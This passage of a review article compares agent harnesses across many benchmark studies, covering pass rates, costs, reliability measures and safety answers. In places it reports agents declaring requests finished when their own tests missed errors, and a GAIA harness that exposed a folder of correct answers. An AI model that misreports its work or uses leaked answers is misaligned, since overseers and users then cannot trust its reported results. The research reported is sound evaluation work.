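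Their observations about how the harnesses fail do not depend on token counts. With both models, Goose tended to stop when it was stuck, OpenHands more often submitted a wrong solution or ran out of turns, and OpenCode ran out of time more often than OpenHands did with MiniMax. Users may therefore have more checking to do with one harness than with another that has the same pass rate.

### A developer's own harness against a neutral one

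AI companies often present their own harness as the best one for their models. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested this claim on 80 private programming tasks, with two attempts at each. The study ran Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's harness and GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's harness, Codex. It also ran both models in deepagents, a harness built on LangGraph that works with models from different companies.

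Neither company's harness had a clear advantage over the neutral one. Opus solved 48.8% of tasks in Anthropic's harness and 50.0% in the neutral one, while GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in Codex and 54.4% in the neutral one. The 95% interval for Opus runs from 10 points worse in Anthropic's harness to 7.5 points better, which is too wide to show that the two harnesses perform equally.

The near-tie for Opus combines two opposite results. Opus scored 9 points lower in Anthropic's harness on 61 tasks that involved changing an existing codebase, but 23.7 points higher there on 19 programming contest problems. If the test had contained equal numbers of both kinds, Anthropic's harness would have led by about 7 points. A contrast this strong would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.003), but Arjmandi divided the tasks this way after seeing the results. GPT-5.5 showed no such pattern, though it solved every contest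 problem in both harnesses, so those problems could not show an advantage for either one.

How unfinished runs were scored mattered almost as much. Arjmandi's system cancelled any run that lasted 20 minutes, then tested whatever code the agent had written. Across the whole study, which also included two other models, 22 of the 81 cancelled runs had already produced a correct patch. In the neutral harness, Opus reached the limit in 32 of 160 attempts, and 11 of those 32 passed. In Anthropic's harness, it reached the limit only once. An earlier design document said such runs would count as failures. Under that rule, the neutral harness's score would have been about 43% instead of 50%, and Anthropic's would have been almost 6 points ahead.

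The study also miscounted tokens. Anthropic's software excludes cached tokens from its input count, while the neutral harness includes them. Arjmandi's program added cached tokens to both counts, so it counted them twice for the neutral harness, and 1,000 input tokens could become 1,950. With the count corrected, each solved task was 30% to 60% more expensive in the neutral harness than in Anthropic's, and about 20% more expensive than in Codex. For Opus, it is unclear which harness cost more, because 58 runs on the Anthropic account have no usage record.

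Two other studies found no benefit from running DeepSeek's models in DeepSeek's own harness. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 21 of Liu and Han's hard tasks in that harness, within the range of its scores in the other three. In the latest version of Claw-SWE-Bench, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did better in three other harnesses than in DeepSeek's.

By contrast, *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of long office-style workflows in several languages, found that Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 92.3% of tasks in Claude Code and 69.8% in Codex. Qwen3.6-35B, which is not an Anthropic model, also did best in Claude Code, so that harness may suit these tasks rather than Anthropic's models in particular. But GLM-5.1 varied by less than one point across the four harnesses tested.

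### What the large spreads measured

The first version of Harness-Bench reported a 23.8-point spread between harnesses. Its score multiplied how much of the task an agent completed by another model's rating of how well the agent had worked, so the spread was not a difference in pass rates. Completion alone still ranged from 60.0% to 81.6%. Each harness made 848 attempts, covering 106 tasks with each of eight models, so variation between reruns is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

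Yao, Tan and colleagues have since rebuilt the benchmark, with 300 tasks, ten models and seven harnesses. On the 274 tasks that do not involve images or other media, the harnesses' average scores range from 60.2 for Nanobot to 67.4 for OpenCode. The original ranking did not carry over. Nanobot, now last, had come first among the configurable harnesses, and OpenClaw, which had come last, is now in the middle. This was not a rerun, because the tasks, scoring, models and software versions all changed.

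Much of the remaining spread comes from one model. Qwen3.8-27B scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose, a gap of 39.2 points. For the other nine models, the best and worst harnesses were between 5.0 and 9.5 points apart. Leaving Qwen out reduces the range of the harness averages from 7.2 points to 4.6.

Some of Qwen's failures in Goose occurred because the model kept trying to open text files with a reading tool that Goose does not have, where other models used the command line. But among 261 inspected runs, this happened on only 33 tasks, so it cannot account for most of the gap. In other cases the model found the information it needed but never wrote the files the task asked for. OpenCode was the best harness for this model in Harness-Bench, but the worst of the three for the same model on Liu and Han's large set.

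Part of each gap of 5 to 9.5 points could also be due to chance, because each combination ran only once. If seven harnesses were equally good and each score had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, as in the SWE-bench reruns, the best and worst scores would still differ by about 4 points on average.

In Claw-SWE-Bench, the success rate depended partly on how the researchers connected the harness to the test. Zheng and colleagues ran OpenClaw with the model GLM 5.1 in two ways. The basic connection required the model to write its changes as a patch, a format in which one wrong line number can make the whole answer unusable. The full connection let the model edit the files and produced the patch automatically. In the current version of the paper, the success rate averaged over three runs was 19.3% with the basic connection and 71.2% with the full one. The first version reported 19.1% and 73.4%.

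With the basic connection, the testing program could not apply 69% of the patches. Of those it could apply, about 63% were correct, not far below the success rate with the full connection. The low score therefore mostly measured whether the model could write a patch in the right format. Differences in scores between harnesses can contain the same kind of error if one harness is better connected to the test than another.

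The current main comparison gives every harness a full connection and runs each combination of harness and model three times on 350 tasks. The seven harnesses still differ by 10.2 points with GLM 5.1, 24.3 with Qwen 3.6-flash and 10.2 with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. With three runs per combination, rerun variation is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

Most of the spread comes from GenericAgent, a harness designed to save tokens, which scored lowest with all three models. Without GenericAgent and a harness derived from it, the gaps are 4.4, 10.3 and 5.6 points. GenericAgent was also by far the cheapest. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it solved 71.5% of the tasks for $12 per full pass through the benchmark, while Hermes Agent solved 81.7% for $36.

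These revisions bring the two sides closer, although neither paper cites Liu and Han. Zheng and colleagues still conclude that success rates vary substantially between harnesses. Both sides find large gaps for particular combinations of model and harness, but the differences are usually small when established coding products run the same model. Dickson describes another study that fits this pattern, HarnessTax from the University of California, Berkeley. Seven models ran every task three times in Claude Code, Codex and a minimal harness called Pi. Pass rates changed by only a few points, while costs varied several-fold.

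Liu and Han found no harness that was consistently best, but in Claw-SWE-Bench, Hermes came first with all three models, 1.9 points ahead of OpenClaw each time. A lead of that size could be chance with one model, but that is less likely with all three. Liu and Han tested neither Hermes nor GenericAgent, so both studies could be right about the harnesses they compared.

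## Do stronger models gain less from a harness?

Established coding products may score so similarly because the models inside them no longer need much help. If a harness works by making up for forgotten steps, poor plans or skipped checks, a model that rarely makes those mistakes should gain less from it. *Training with Harnesses* (2026) draws this conclusion and predicts that parts of the harness will disappear as models learn to do that work themselves. If so, a gain measured today will not last, and a company could spend months building a harness that the next model doesn't need.

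Stronger models may also gain more from a harness, because a model has to be fairly capable to use help. *Harnesses pay where models vary* describes an experiment in which Anthropic let a small model consult Claude Opus 4.8 during a technical setup task. The small model did not improve significantly, even after training meant to teach it to use the advice. Anthropic thinks small models do not know what to ask.

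Earlier evidence is mixed too. In the Freehand experiments, elaborate harnesses helped weaker models and held back stronger ones, and the disputed 45% threshold is a similar claim about teams of agents. But the clearest effects Liu and Han found, one harmful and one helpful, depended on which model was paired with which harness.

A strong model can also appear to gain little from a harness for reasons other than its strength. Its developer may have trained it on one harness, so the measured gain depends on which harnesses researchers compare. Or the tasks may be so easy that the model solves nearly all of them anyway. The harness might still help on harder ones.

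### A pre-registered test on GAIA

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested the prediction directly and published the hypotheses before collecting the data. GAIA tests general assistants with questions that may require web browsing, file reading and calculation. Starace used 53 questions from Level 1 and 86 harder ones from Level 2, and ran every combination of model and harness three times on each question.

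The simplest harness was ReAct, in which one agent alternates between reasoning and acting. In the planner-actor-rater harness, one role writes a plan, another carries it out with tools, and a third checks the answer and can send it back for more work. In the planner-then-executor harness, the model writes a complete plan without using tools and then carries it out from a fresh prompt. The same model fills every role, and no condition used a bare model.

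The table shows the percentage of correct answers. It leaves out 314 runs that failed because of a software fault.

| Model | Level 1: ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor | Level 2: ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.9 | 48.3 | 23.4 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.0 | 78.9 | 79.5 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 |
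| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.0 | 80.7 | 83.6 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 78.6 | 83.0 | 84.3 | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.1 | 84.3 | 84.9 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |

Starace predicted that the gap between the best and worst harness would be smaller for more capable models. The Claude models fit this at Level 1, where the gap was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. At Level 2 the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so Opus, the strongest of the three, was the most sensitive to the harness. A regression confirmed that the harness's effect varied between models (p < 0.0001), but not in the predicted direction.

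On Level 2, all three Claude models did clearly better with the planner-actor-rater harness than with ReAct, gaining 19 to 28 points. Gemini gained 6 points and GPT-5.5 gained 2, but either gain could be due to chance. Starace concludes that the benefit depends on the model's family rather than its capability.

The main weakness is that ReAct used a web browser, while the two planning harnesses used a search tool and a text editor, so any comparison with ReAct reflects differences in tools as well as structure. Opus scored between 81% and 84% at both levels in the planning harnesses, but fell from 83% to 56% in ReAct. That drop may reflect trouble with the browser on harder questions more than a benefit of planning. The search tool also used each company's own search service where one was available, which could account for some of the difference between model families.

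The two planning harnesses had identical tools, so comparing them avoids this problem. At Level 2, their scores were about 1 point apart for Opus, 3 for Sonnet and 26 for Haiku, which is the pattern Starace originally predicted. The gap was 4 points for GPT-5.5 but 11 for Gemini, so the pattern does not extend neatly to other model families. A model that is more sensitive to the choice of harness also does not necessarily gain more from using one. At Level 1, Haiku gained almost nothing from the planner-actor-rater harness, and the planner-then-executor harness halved its score.

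The 28-point gap for Opus is uncertain because a software fault stopped some Claude runs in the planning harnesses. Anthropic's service returned an error code that its own software library could not read. If those runs count as wrong answers, the gap shrinks to 14 points. Leaving them out may exaggerate the gap, because the fault affected runs long enough for the harness to have removed earlier material from the context, and long runs probably involve harder questions.

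Starace had also planned to turn on the models' reasoning modes, but decided against it because the cost was unpredictable. Reasoning gives a model room to plan, as do two of the harnesses, so those harnesses may look more useful here than in ordinary use. Some models reason by default, so the five models may also have differed in whether they reasoned.

A more structured harness was sometimes cheaper. At Level 2, ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with about nine for planner-actor-rater and six for planner-then-executor. Gemini in the planner-then-executor harness was the most accurate combination at that level and the cheapest, at $0.23 per correct answer. Among Level 2 attempts that met a tool error, a larger share still ended with the right answer in the planning harnesses (57% and 51%) than in ReAct (38%), though different tools may produce different kinds of error.

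### Where stronger models gained less

Naresh Jain's web-service experiment supports the prediction more clearly. GPT-6 Sol succeeded in all ten runs with or without the extra harness, which raised its cost and almost tripled its running time. The cheaper model, which Jain identifies as GPT-6 Luna in *Are Harnesses Worth the Cost?* (2026), succeeded in three of ten runs without the harness and all ten with it. A difference that large would arise by chance about three times in 1,000.

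Luna's failed runs came close, each passing at least 144 of the 178 tests, according to *Harnesses pay where models vary*. For example, Luna returned the wrong status code when a request timed out, or read a setting under the wrong name. The harness helped partly by supplying information through its specifications and worked examples. Jain did not measure the effect of those documents separately from the effect of running checks against them. If most of the benefit came from the documents, adding them to Luna's prompt might have been nearly as effective and much cheaper.

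The business software company Ramp tested more models on a coding benchmark, running each one in its developer's own harness and in a generic harness that offered only a command line. *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026) compared the results for 13 models with their scores on an intelligence index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The table shows the three largest losses in the generic harness and the three best results.

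| Model | Intelligence index | Developer's harness | Generic harness | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 points |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 points |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 points |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 points |

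Models with higher index scores tended to lose less in the generic harness. The p-value is 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 cut-off, and the index accounts for about 30% of the variation in score changes. Muse Wonder and GPT-6.1 Terra have almost the same index score, yet one lost less than a point and the other almost ten, so strength cannot be the whole explanation. Small changes, such as the gain for Opus 5.5, could be chance. But micjm measured strength with a separate index instead of the baseline score, so the analysis avoids the built-in pattern of shrinking gains that Yang and Shi warned about.

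*HarnessX* (2026) also reports smaller gains for stronger models. In its system, Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly revises a harness. On ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, the revisions raised the success rate by 44 points for the small model Qwen3.5-9B, 21 for GPT-5.4 and 11 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. *HarnessX* notes that models with lower starting scores gained more, so some of the difference may reflect how many failures were left to fix. A task counted as solved if either of two attempts succeeded, so these figures do not show whether the models became more consistent.

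### Gains that do not follow strength

A harness can also help one leading model while making others worse. In *WybeCoder*, Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues (2026) had models write programs and prove in Lean, a proof-checking language, that the programs met their specifications. In the simpler design, a sequential agent wrote a version, read Lean's error messages and tried again. The other design split the proof into subgoals and gave them to separate agents. If an agent judged its subgoal impossible to prove, the system revised the program and reused whatever earlier proofs it could.

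The table gives the percentage of problems solved on Verina, a benchmark of 189 programming tasks.

| Model | Sequential agent | Subgoals | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.1% | 66.7% | −7.4 points |
| GPT-5 | 64.6% | 57.7% | −6.9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.3% | 51.9% | −11.4 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.6% | 57.7% | +2.1 points |

Gemini had the lowest score with the sequential agent and was the only model to gain from the subgoal design, roughly as the prediction implies. But Sonnet lost more than Opus, the stronger model from the same company. Gemini's gain in the table is also only about four problems, and the subgoal design was allowed twice as many turns in total (1,024 against 512). Gloeckle and colleagues still describe Gemini's advantage as significant. They also saw the subgoal design keep making progress over hundreds of model calls on difficult sorting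 algorithms, though they call that evidence anecdotal. Splitting the work might therefore be more useful on longer proofs than on most of this benchmark.

A weak model does not automatically benefit as its harness develops, either. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the open model Qwen3-Next-80B in 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding harness, running each of 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks twice per release. The model solved 30.5% on average, which left plenty of room for improvement, but its success rate showed no significant trend over the releases (p = 0.231).

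Token use did rise, from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest. The initial prompt had grown by 8%, and the model took 18% more turns. One update increased token use by 52% while the success rate stayed at 26%. That update passed all of the project's automated tests, which checked whether the software worked but not how well the agent did its tasks or how many tokens it used.

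The success rates of the releases ranged from 23% to 39%, but much of that range is probably due to chance. Two runs of the same release had different outcomes on 12.3% of tasks, close to the rate Liu and Han found for reruns. At that rate, the highest and lowest success rates among 35 equally good releases would typically differ by about ten percentage points. Some releases may have been better than others, but it is hard to tell which from this test.

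The experiment also limited each task to ten minutes, which may have hurt later releases because they took more turns. And Alibaba may have designed those releases for newer models than the one tested. The experiment found no measurable gain from further development of the harness, but it can't show that the harness was useless, because Ben Sghaier and colleagues did not run the model without one.

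### Models trained on one harness

A model can do well in a harness because it was trained on runs from that harness. Developers often train coding models on records of successful runs, which contain the tool names, formats and working patterns of the harness that produced them. In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) tested four such models and the two general models they were built from. The table gives the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks that each model solved.

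| Model | OpenHands | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, before coding training | 25.2 | 14.0 | 27.6 | 26.8 |
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B | 49.7 | 20.4 | 35.8 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, before coding training | 29.0 | 8.0 | 18.4 | 23.2 |
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B | 52.6 | 37.6 | 8.4 | 44.2 |
| SERA-32B | 54.2 | 26.4 | 35.8 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-32B-Nex-N1 | 50.5 | 15.6 | 26.2 | 50.8 |

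The Nebius model, trained on runs in OpenHands, scored 29 points lower in mini-SWE-agent. SWE-Lego's score fell even further in OpenCode, but mostly because OpenCode could not read the format of the model's tool requests. Thangarajah and colleagues attribute the drops to training, because the two general models' scores varied less.

That conclusion is partly right. In 15 of the 16 combinations, the trained model still beat the general model it came from, so training usually helped in unfamiliar harnesses too, though by less. Qwen3-32B, which had no coding training, also fell from 29% to 8%, a larger proportional drop than the Nebius model's. Differences in test conditions may account for some of the gaps, because the OpenHands scores of all four trained models are published figures, while the researchers measured the scores in the other three harnesses themselves.

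Thangarajah and colleagues suspect that the models learned one harness's way of planning. When they asked two of the models to write a plan first, scores in Claude Code and OpenCode rose by about 2 points. The gain was consistent but small compared with the drops the researchers were trying to explain.

Training a model in more than one harness can reduce the problem. In *OpenForgeRL* (2026), a model trained only in the ZeroClaw harness improved by 13.5 points there, but by 4.6 in Codex and 3.3 in OpenClaw. Training in all three raised the gains to 16.0, 20.3 and 9.5 points. Models can still fail badly in unfamiliar harnesses. *Orchard* (2026) reports that its model solved 64.3% of SWE-bench Verified tasks in mini-SWE-agent but 20.1% in Kimi-CLI, which it was not trained in. Another model, OpenSWE-32B, solved none in Kimi-CLI.

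These are mostly small open models, and leading companies may train theirs on a wider range of harnesses. Arjmandi found that neither Claude Opus 4.8 nor GPT-5.5 did better on average in its developer's own harness. But less capable models can also show small gaps. Vats and Golev tested two open models, and each model's score varied by at most 8 points between harnesses.

Training can also make a harness unnecessary by teaching the model to do the harness's job. In *Training with Harnesses*, models trained with a harness performed at least as well after it was removed. On a legal benchmark, the model had learned to weigh the possible charges itself, and restoring the harness sometimes made its answers worse because it retrieved similar cases that pointed to obvious but incorrect charges. A strong model that seems not to need a harness may therefore owe some of its strength to training with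 one.

The value of a harness can change whenever the developer retrains the model. *CoEvoBench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can improve a model and its harness together, describes a training update that at first let the model solve five more tasks than the original. After a later revision of the harness, the same update hurt performance.

### Tasks too easy to show a difference

GPT-6 Sol passed every test without Jain's harness, so the harness could not have improved its results. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash also completed the task unaided on their first try in exploratory runs. Starace had the same problem when testing whether planning helps with questions that involve documents. Gemini and GPT-5.5 answered all of the Level 2 document questions correctly with ReAct, so planning could not raise their scores.

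The effect appears before a score reaches 100%. *HarnessCompass* (2026), another system that revises harnesses automatically, reports results by software project. With GPT-5.4, the revised harness barely changed the score on scikit-learn, where the original harness already solved 73.4% of tasks, and gains were largest where the original was weakest. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the score on astropy rose from 45.5% to 63.6%, or about four more of its 22 tasks.

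One way to allow for this is to measure the share of a model's failures that the harness removes. A harness that halves failures raises a 40% score to 70% and a 90% score to 95%. The stronger model gains a sixth as many points, even though the harness removes the same share of its failures.

Ramp's data support the prediction on this measure too. Moving from the generic harness to each developer's own removed about 25% of GPT-6.1 Terra's failures and 17% of GPT-6 Luna's, but less than 2% of Claude Fable 5.2's. Fable failed 27% of the tasks in the generic harness, so easy tasks do not explain its small gain. It may have gained little because it is a stronger model, or because its training prepared it equally well for both harnesses. Starace's Level 2 results show the opposite pattern. The best harness removed 63% of Opus's failures in ReAct and 28% of Haiku's, but the different tools may account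 for much of that.

To separate the explanations, researchers would need models of different strengths from one family, identical tools, harnesses that none of the models trained on, and tasks that even the strongest model often fails. A developer with one job to do can instead try each new model several times in the simplest harness that can do the work. For models that already succeed consistently, Jain recommends running the tests once at the end instead of throughout the job, but has not yet measured how well that works.

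## Are wrapped models more consistent and robust, or only more accurate?

There is little evidence that elaborate harnesses make models steadier, which could make a harness worth using even if the average score stayed the same. The most detailed reliability measurements compare models in a single harness, so they cannot show what the harness contributes. Studies that varied the harness found that more elaborate ones did not generally make models steadier, and some models became less dependable.

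### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They tested 15 models on GAIA's 165 validation questions and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, leaving out 24 other airline tasks in which earlier researchers had found errors. Each model attempted each task five times.

Outcome consistency is the average over tasks of

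(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the outcome never changes. With five runs, the score equals 1 minus 1.6 times the flip rate. An early version of the paper used a faulty formula that gave zero to every task with mixed outcomes, so its consistency figures were too low.

Two other measures compare how the runs unfolded. Trajectory consistency measures whether the agent took the same types of action, and whether it took them in the same order. Resource consistency is e^(−v), where v is the average, across resources such as cost and time, of the standard deviation divided by the mean. If the standard deviation averages 20% of the mean, the score is 0.82. Overall consistency gives equal weight to outcomes, trajectories and resources.

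Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness as accuracy under changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1, so a fall from 80% to 72% scores 0.90. Because of the cap, a chance rise in accuracy cannot offset a chance fall, which pulls average scores slightly below 1 even when the changed conditions have no effect. To change the conditions, they made tools fail with a probability of 20%, changed the names and formats that the tools use, and had GPT-4o reword each task in five ways.

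To measure predictability, they asked the agent after each task how confident it was, on a scale from 0 to 1. The main score is

1 − average of (c − y)²,

where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that is 90% confident and fails loses 0.81 on that task. Separate scores cover calibration (whether tasks with 80% confidence succeed 80% of the time) and discrimination, which is the chance that a random success had a higher stated confidence than a random failure. A discrimination score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

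The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a rule violation and the average severity of those violations. A language model identifies the violations, and each has a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. An agent that caused the worst kind of harm in one task out of 100 and broke no other rules would score 0.99, so an agent with a very high score can still have serious failures.

### Tool faults, rewording and model size

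Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's public dashboard, gives updated scores for the 15 agents.

| Measure | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Resource consistency | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Discrimination | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Robustness to tool faults | 0.81 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to changed tool formats | 0.82 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
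| Robustness to reworded tasks | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Safety | 0.77 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The outcome scores correspond to flip rates between 8% and 28%, a range that includes the 13% Liu and Han found when they reran coding agents.

Most agents tolerated tool faults well, and eight of the 15 lost no accuracy. Rewording the task hurt every agent more than tool faults did. In the worst case in Princeton's *Robustness on GAIA* table, an agent kept only 60% of its normal accuracy. This is probably because a failed tool usually returns an error message, which prompts the model to try again, while a misread instruction produces no error. Some of GPT-4o's rewordings may also have slightly changed a task's meaning.

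More accurate agents were not always more consistent. On Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA* table, an agent with 34.7% accuracy ranks first with a consistency score of 0.72, ahead of agents with 71.5% accuracy (0.67) and 74.7% accuracy (0.63). The same agent ranks last for robustness. But on Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* table, the top agent has 83.1% accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues report that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a problem. A weak model can also score well on consistency by failing the same tasks every time.

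Accuracy has improved faster than reliability. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors, but Princeton researchers found them no more reliable on GAIA. The agent with the highest overall accuracy, 80.0%, had a discrimination score of only 0.54, so its stated confidence was almost useless for choosing which answers to check.

Rabanser and colleagues used one harness for each benchmark, varied only the model, and had no bare model for comparison, so their data don't directly show whether a harness makes a model more consistent or robust. They warn that other harnesses could produce very different results.

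Before publishing the final results, Princeton fixed two problems in the GAIA harness that could distort the scores. The harness lacked a software component needed to read Excel files, so the agent failed every task that included one. The formula for outcome consistency would count those failures as perfectly consistent. The harness also gave the agent access to a folder containing the correct answers.

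### The same bug in rewritten code

In *A Jagged Frontier*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) did vary the harness. They tested whether coding agents still fix a bug when the surrounding code looks different but works the same. Their program can swap the two branches of an if-statement, rename variables, or insert code that never runs. Some of the inserted code contains words from the bug report, so an agent that searches for those words finds a decoy.

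Four models (Qwen 3.6-27B, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.5) each ran in both mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. The 54 tasks came from SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro. Each agent attempted the original version of a task 20 times and 20 rewritten versions once each, which helps separate the effect of the rewriting from ordinary variation between runs.

The success rate fell in 13 of the 16 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, but the fall was statistically significant in only six. The table gives averages over the four models.

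| Benchmark | Harness | Success on original code | Fall on rewritten code |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | mini-SWE-agent | 89.1% | 1.3 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenCode | 81.2% | 1.9 points |
| SWE-bench Pro | mini-SWE-agent | 76.4% | 1.9 points |
| SWE-bench Pro | OpenCode | 79.3% | 3.7 points |

The agents in mini-SWE-agent lost less on average, even on SWE-bench Pro, where they started with a lower score. All the losses are small, and the four averages would score between 0.95 and 0.99 on the scale that Rabanser and colleagues use.

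Which model was most robust depended on the harness. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen lost the least of the four models in mini-SWE-agent (0.2 points) but the most in OpenCode (5.5 points). MiniMax lost more in mini-SWE-agent (2.7 points) than in OpenCode (0.5 points).

A few tasks can change these figures a lot. The biggest loss in the study, 6.7 points, was for Opus in mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Pro, and three tasks account for about two-thirds of it. Because the study covers so few tasks and models, the simpler harness's advantage may not hold elsewhere.

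Rewriting the code had a clearer effect on cost. Among successful runs, Mahmud and colleagues found that it raised the cost of every combination on SWE-bench Verified by 4% to 23%. On SWE-bench Pro, costs rose by 9% to 13% in OpenCode and hardly changed in mini-SWE-agent. An agent may therefore still fix a bug in unfamiliar code but spend more finding it.

### Twenty requests in a row

A benchmark of separate tasks gives the agent a fresh start each time, so a mistake affects only one result. In real projects, later work builds on earlier work. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) turns the histories of 140 open-source Python projects into 280 chains of 20 requests each. The agent gets each request in a new conversation and works on whatever code the previous request left behind. Hidden tests grade every step, but the agent never learns the result.

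Ten models running in mini-SWE-agent completed about 95% of single requests on code known to be correct. They finished only 51% of chains of requests with every test passing at the end, and only 39% without missing a request or breaking an earlier test along the way.

Long chains of requests test reliability better than single requests, partly because they magnify small differences. An agent that completes 95% of single requests looks almost the same as one that completes 97%, and a rerun could reverse their order. But if a chain has 20 requests that must all succeed, and failures are independent, the first agent finishes 36% of chains and the second 54%.

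The second is that chains show how mistakes the agent doesn't notice affect later requests. Agents usually declared a request finished when their own tests passed, even if those tests missed an error. After such an error, the next request failed about twice as often. Some of that increase occurs because hard requests tend to come together, but the same requests still failed 9 to 19 points less often when the agent started from the developers' own code.

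Cuadron and Gupta also ran four of the models on 58 chains in three other harnesses, restarting the harness for each request. Codex and OpenHands have many more features than mini-SWE-agent, while Pi is minimal, like mini-SWE-agent. The table shows how many of the 58 chains each model completed in each harness.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Codex | OpenHands | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 39 | 31 | 34 | 35 |
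| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32 | 28 | 32 | 23 |
| Kimi K3 | 30 | 27 | 28 | 22 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 32 | 15 | 22 | 24 |

With every model, mini-SWE-agent completed at least as many chains as any other harness. In five of the 12 comparisons, the 95% interval for the difference lies entirely below zero. OpenAI's harness, Codex, did not help OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Twelve chains counted as failures because they stalled or the grading program crashed, too few to explain the total shortfall of 78 chains.

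GLM-5.3-Flash broke a previously passing test in 26% of chains in mini-SWE-agent, 36% in Pi, 47% in OpenHands and 62% in Codex. The rate changed much less for the other three models, so the increase seems to come from how GLM-5.3-Flash responds to unfamiliar harnesses rather than from something that affects every model.

For those other three models, the richer harnesses did about as well as mini-SWE-agent on the stricter measure, which fails a chain for any miss or broken test along the way. By that count, the three models together completed 68 chains in mini-SWE-agent, 68 in Codex and 71 in OpenHands. The richer harnesses fell behind on the main measure because fewer of their runs repaired earlier mistakes by the end. Each combination of model and harness ran only once per chain, so small differences could be chance.

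The comparison also did not allow the harnesses to carry notes or a conversation from one request to the next. Carrying these over may matter more than the choice of harness. When Cuadron and Gupta kept one conversation open for the whole chain, Claude Fable 5 passed every request in 184 of 280 chains (66%). With a new conversation for each request, it completed 38% of chains on the stricter measure. The two measures may treat broken tests differently, so the gap is only approximate.

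Outside checking also helped. When the agent learned only that its last request had failed and had one attempt to repair it, average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%. But the repairs also raised, by 3 to 9 points, the share of chains in which a test broke.

A second model could not provide that check. The ten models were right 53% of the time when judging whether a finished piece of code was correct. The more lenient models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code and, at best, only slightly more of the correct code. Approval from one of them would multiply the odds that the code is right by at most 1.2. Adding such a reviewer to a harness would therefore raise the agent's cost while barely improving its reliability.

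### Safety answers with and without a harness

Most safety tests question a bare model, although companies often use the same model inside an agent. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether the results also hold for agents. The study collected 62,808 answers from six models in four arrangements and analysed 60,112 after exclusions. The questions cover social bias, common misconceptions, sycophancy (agreeing with the user to please them) and whether the model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones.

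One of the four arrangements was a bare model, which few studies of harnesses include. In ReAct, the model could use a calculator, a text search and a notepad. In the multi-agent arrangement, a critic reviewed the answer and the first agent could revise it once. In map-reduce, the model split the question into parts, answered each part separately and combined the results.

| Arrangement | Safe answers | Difference from bare model | 95% interval |
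|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model | 75.9% | | |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 points | −1.2 to −0.2 |
| Multi-agent | 75.0% | −0.8 points | −1.5 to −0.2 |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 points | −8.1 to −6.4 |

Before collecting the data, Gringras decided to treat differences of up to 2 points as negligible, and the differences for both ReAct and the multi-agent arrangement fall within that limit. The ReAct result is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the model used a tool in only about a quarter of the recorded runs. In the rest, ReAct was a single call with a longer prompt.

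Map-reduce did worse partly because the calls that worked on the separate parts rarely included the answer options, even though most of the items were multiple-choice. When Gringras added the options to those calls, four of five models recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost. Llama 4 recovered nothing, so missing options cannot be the whole explanation.

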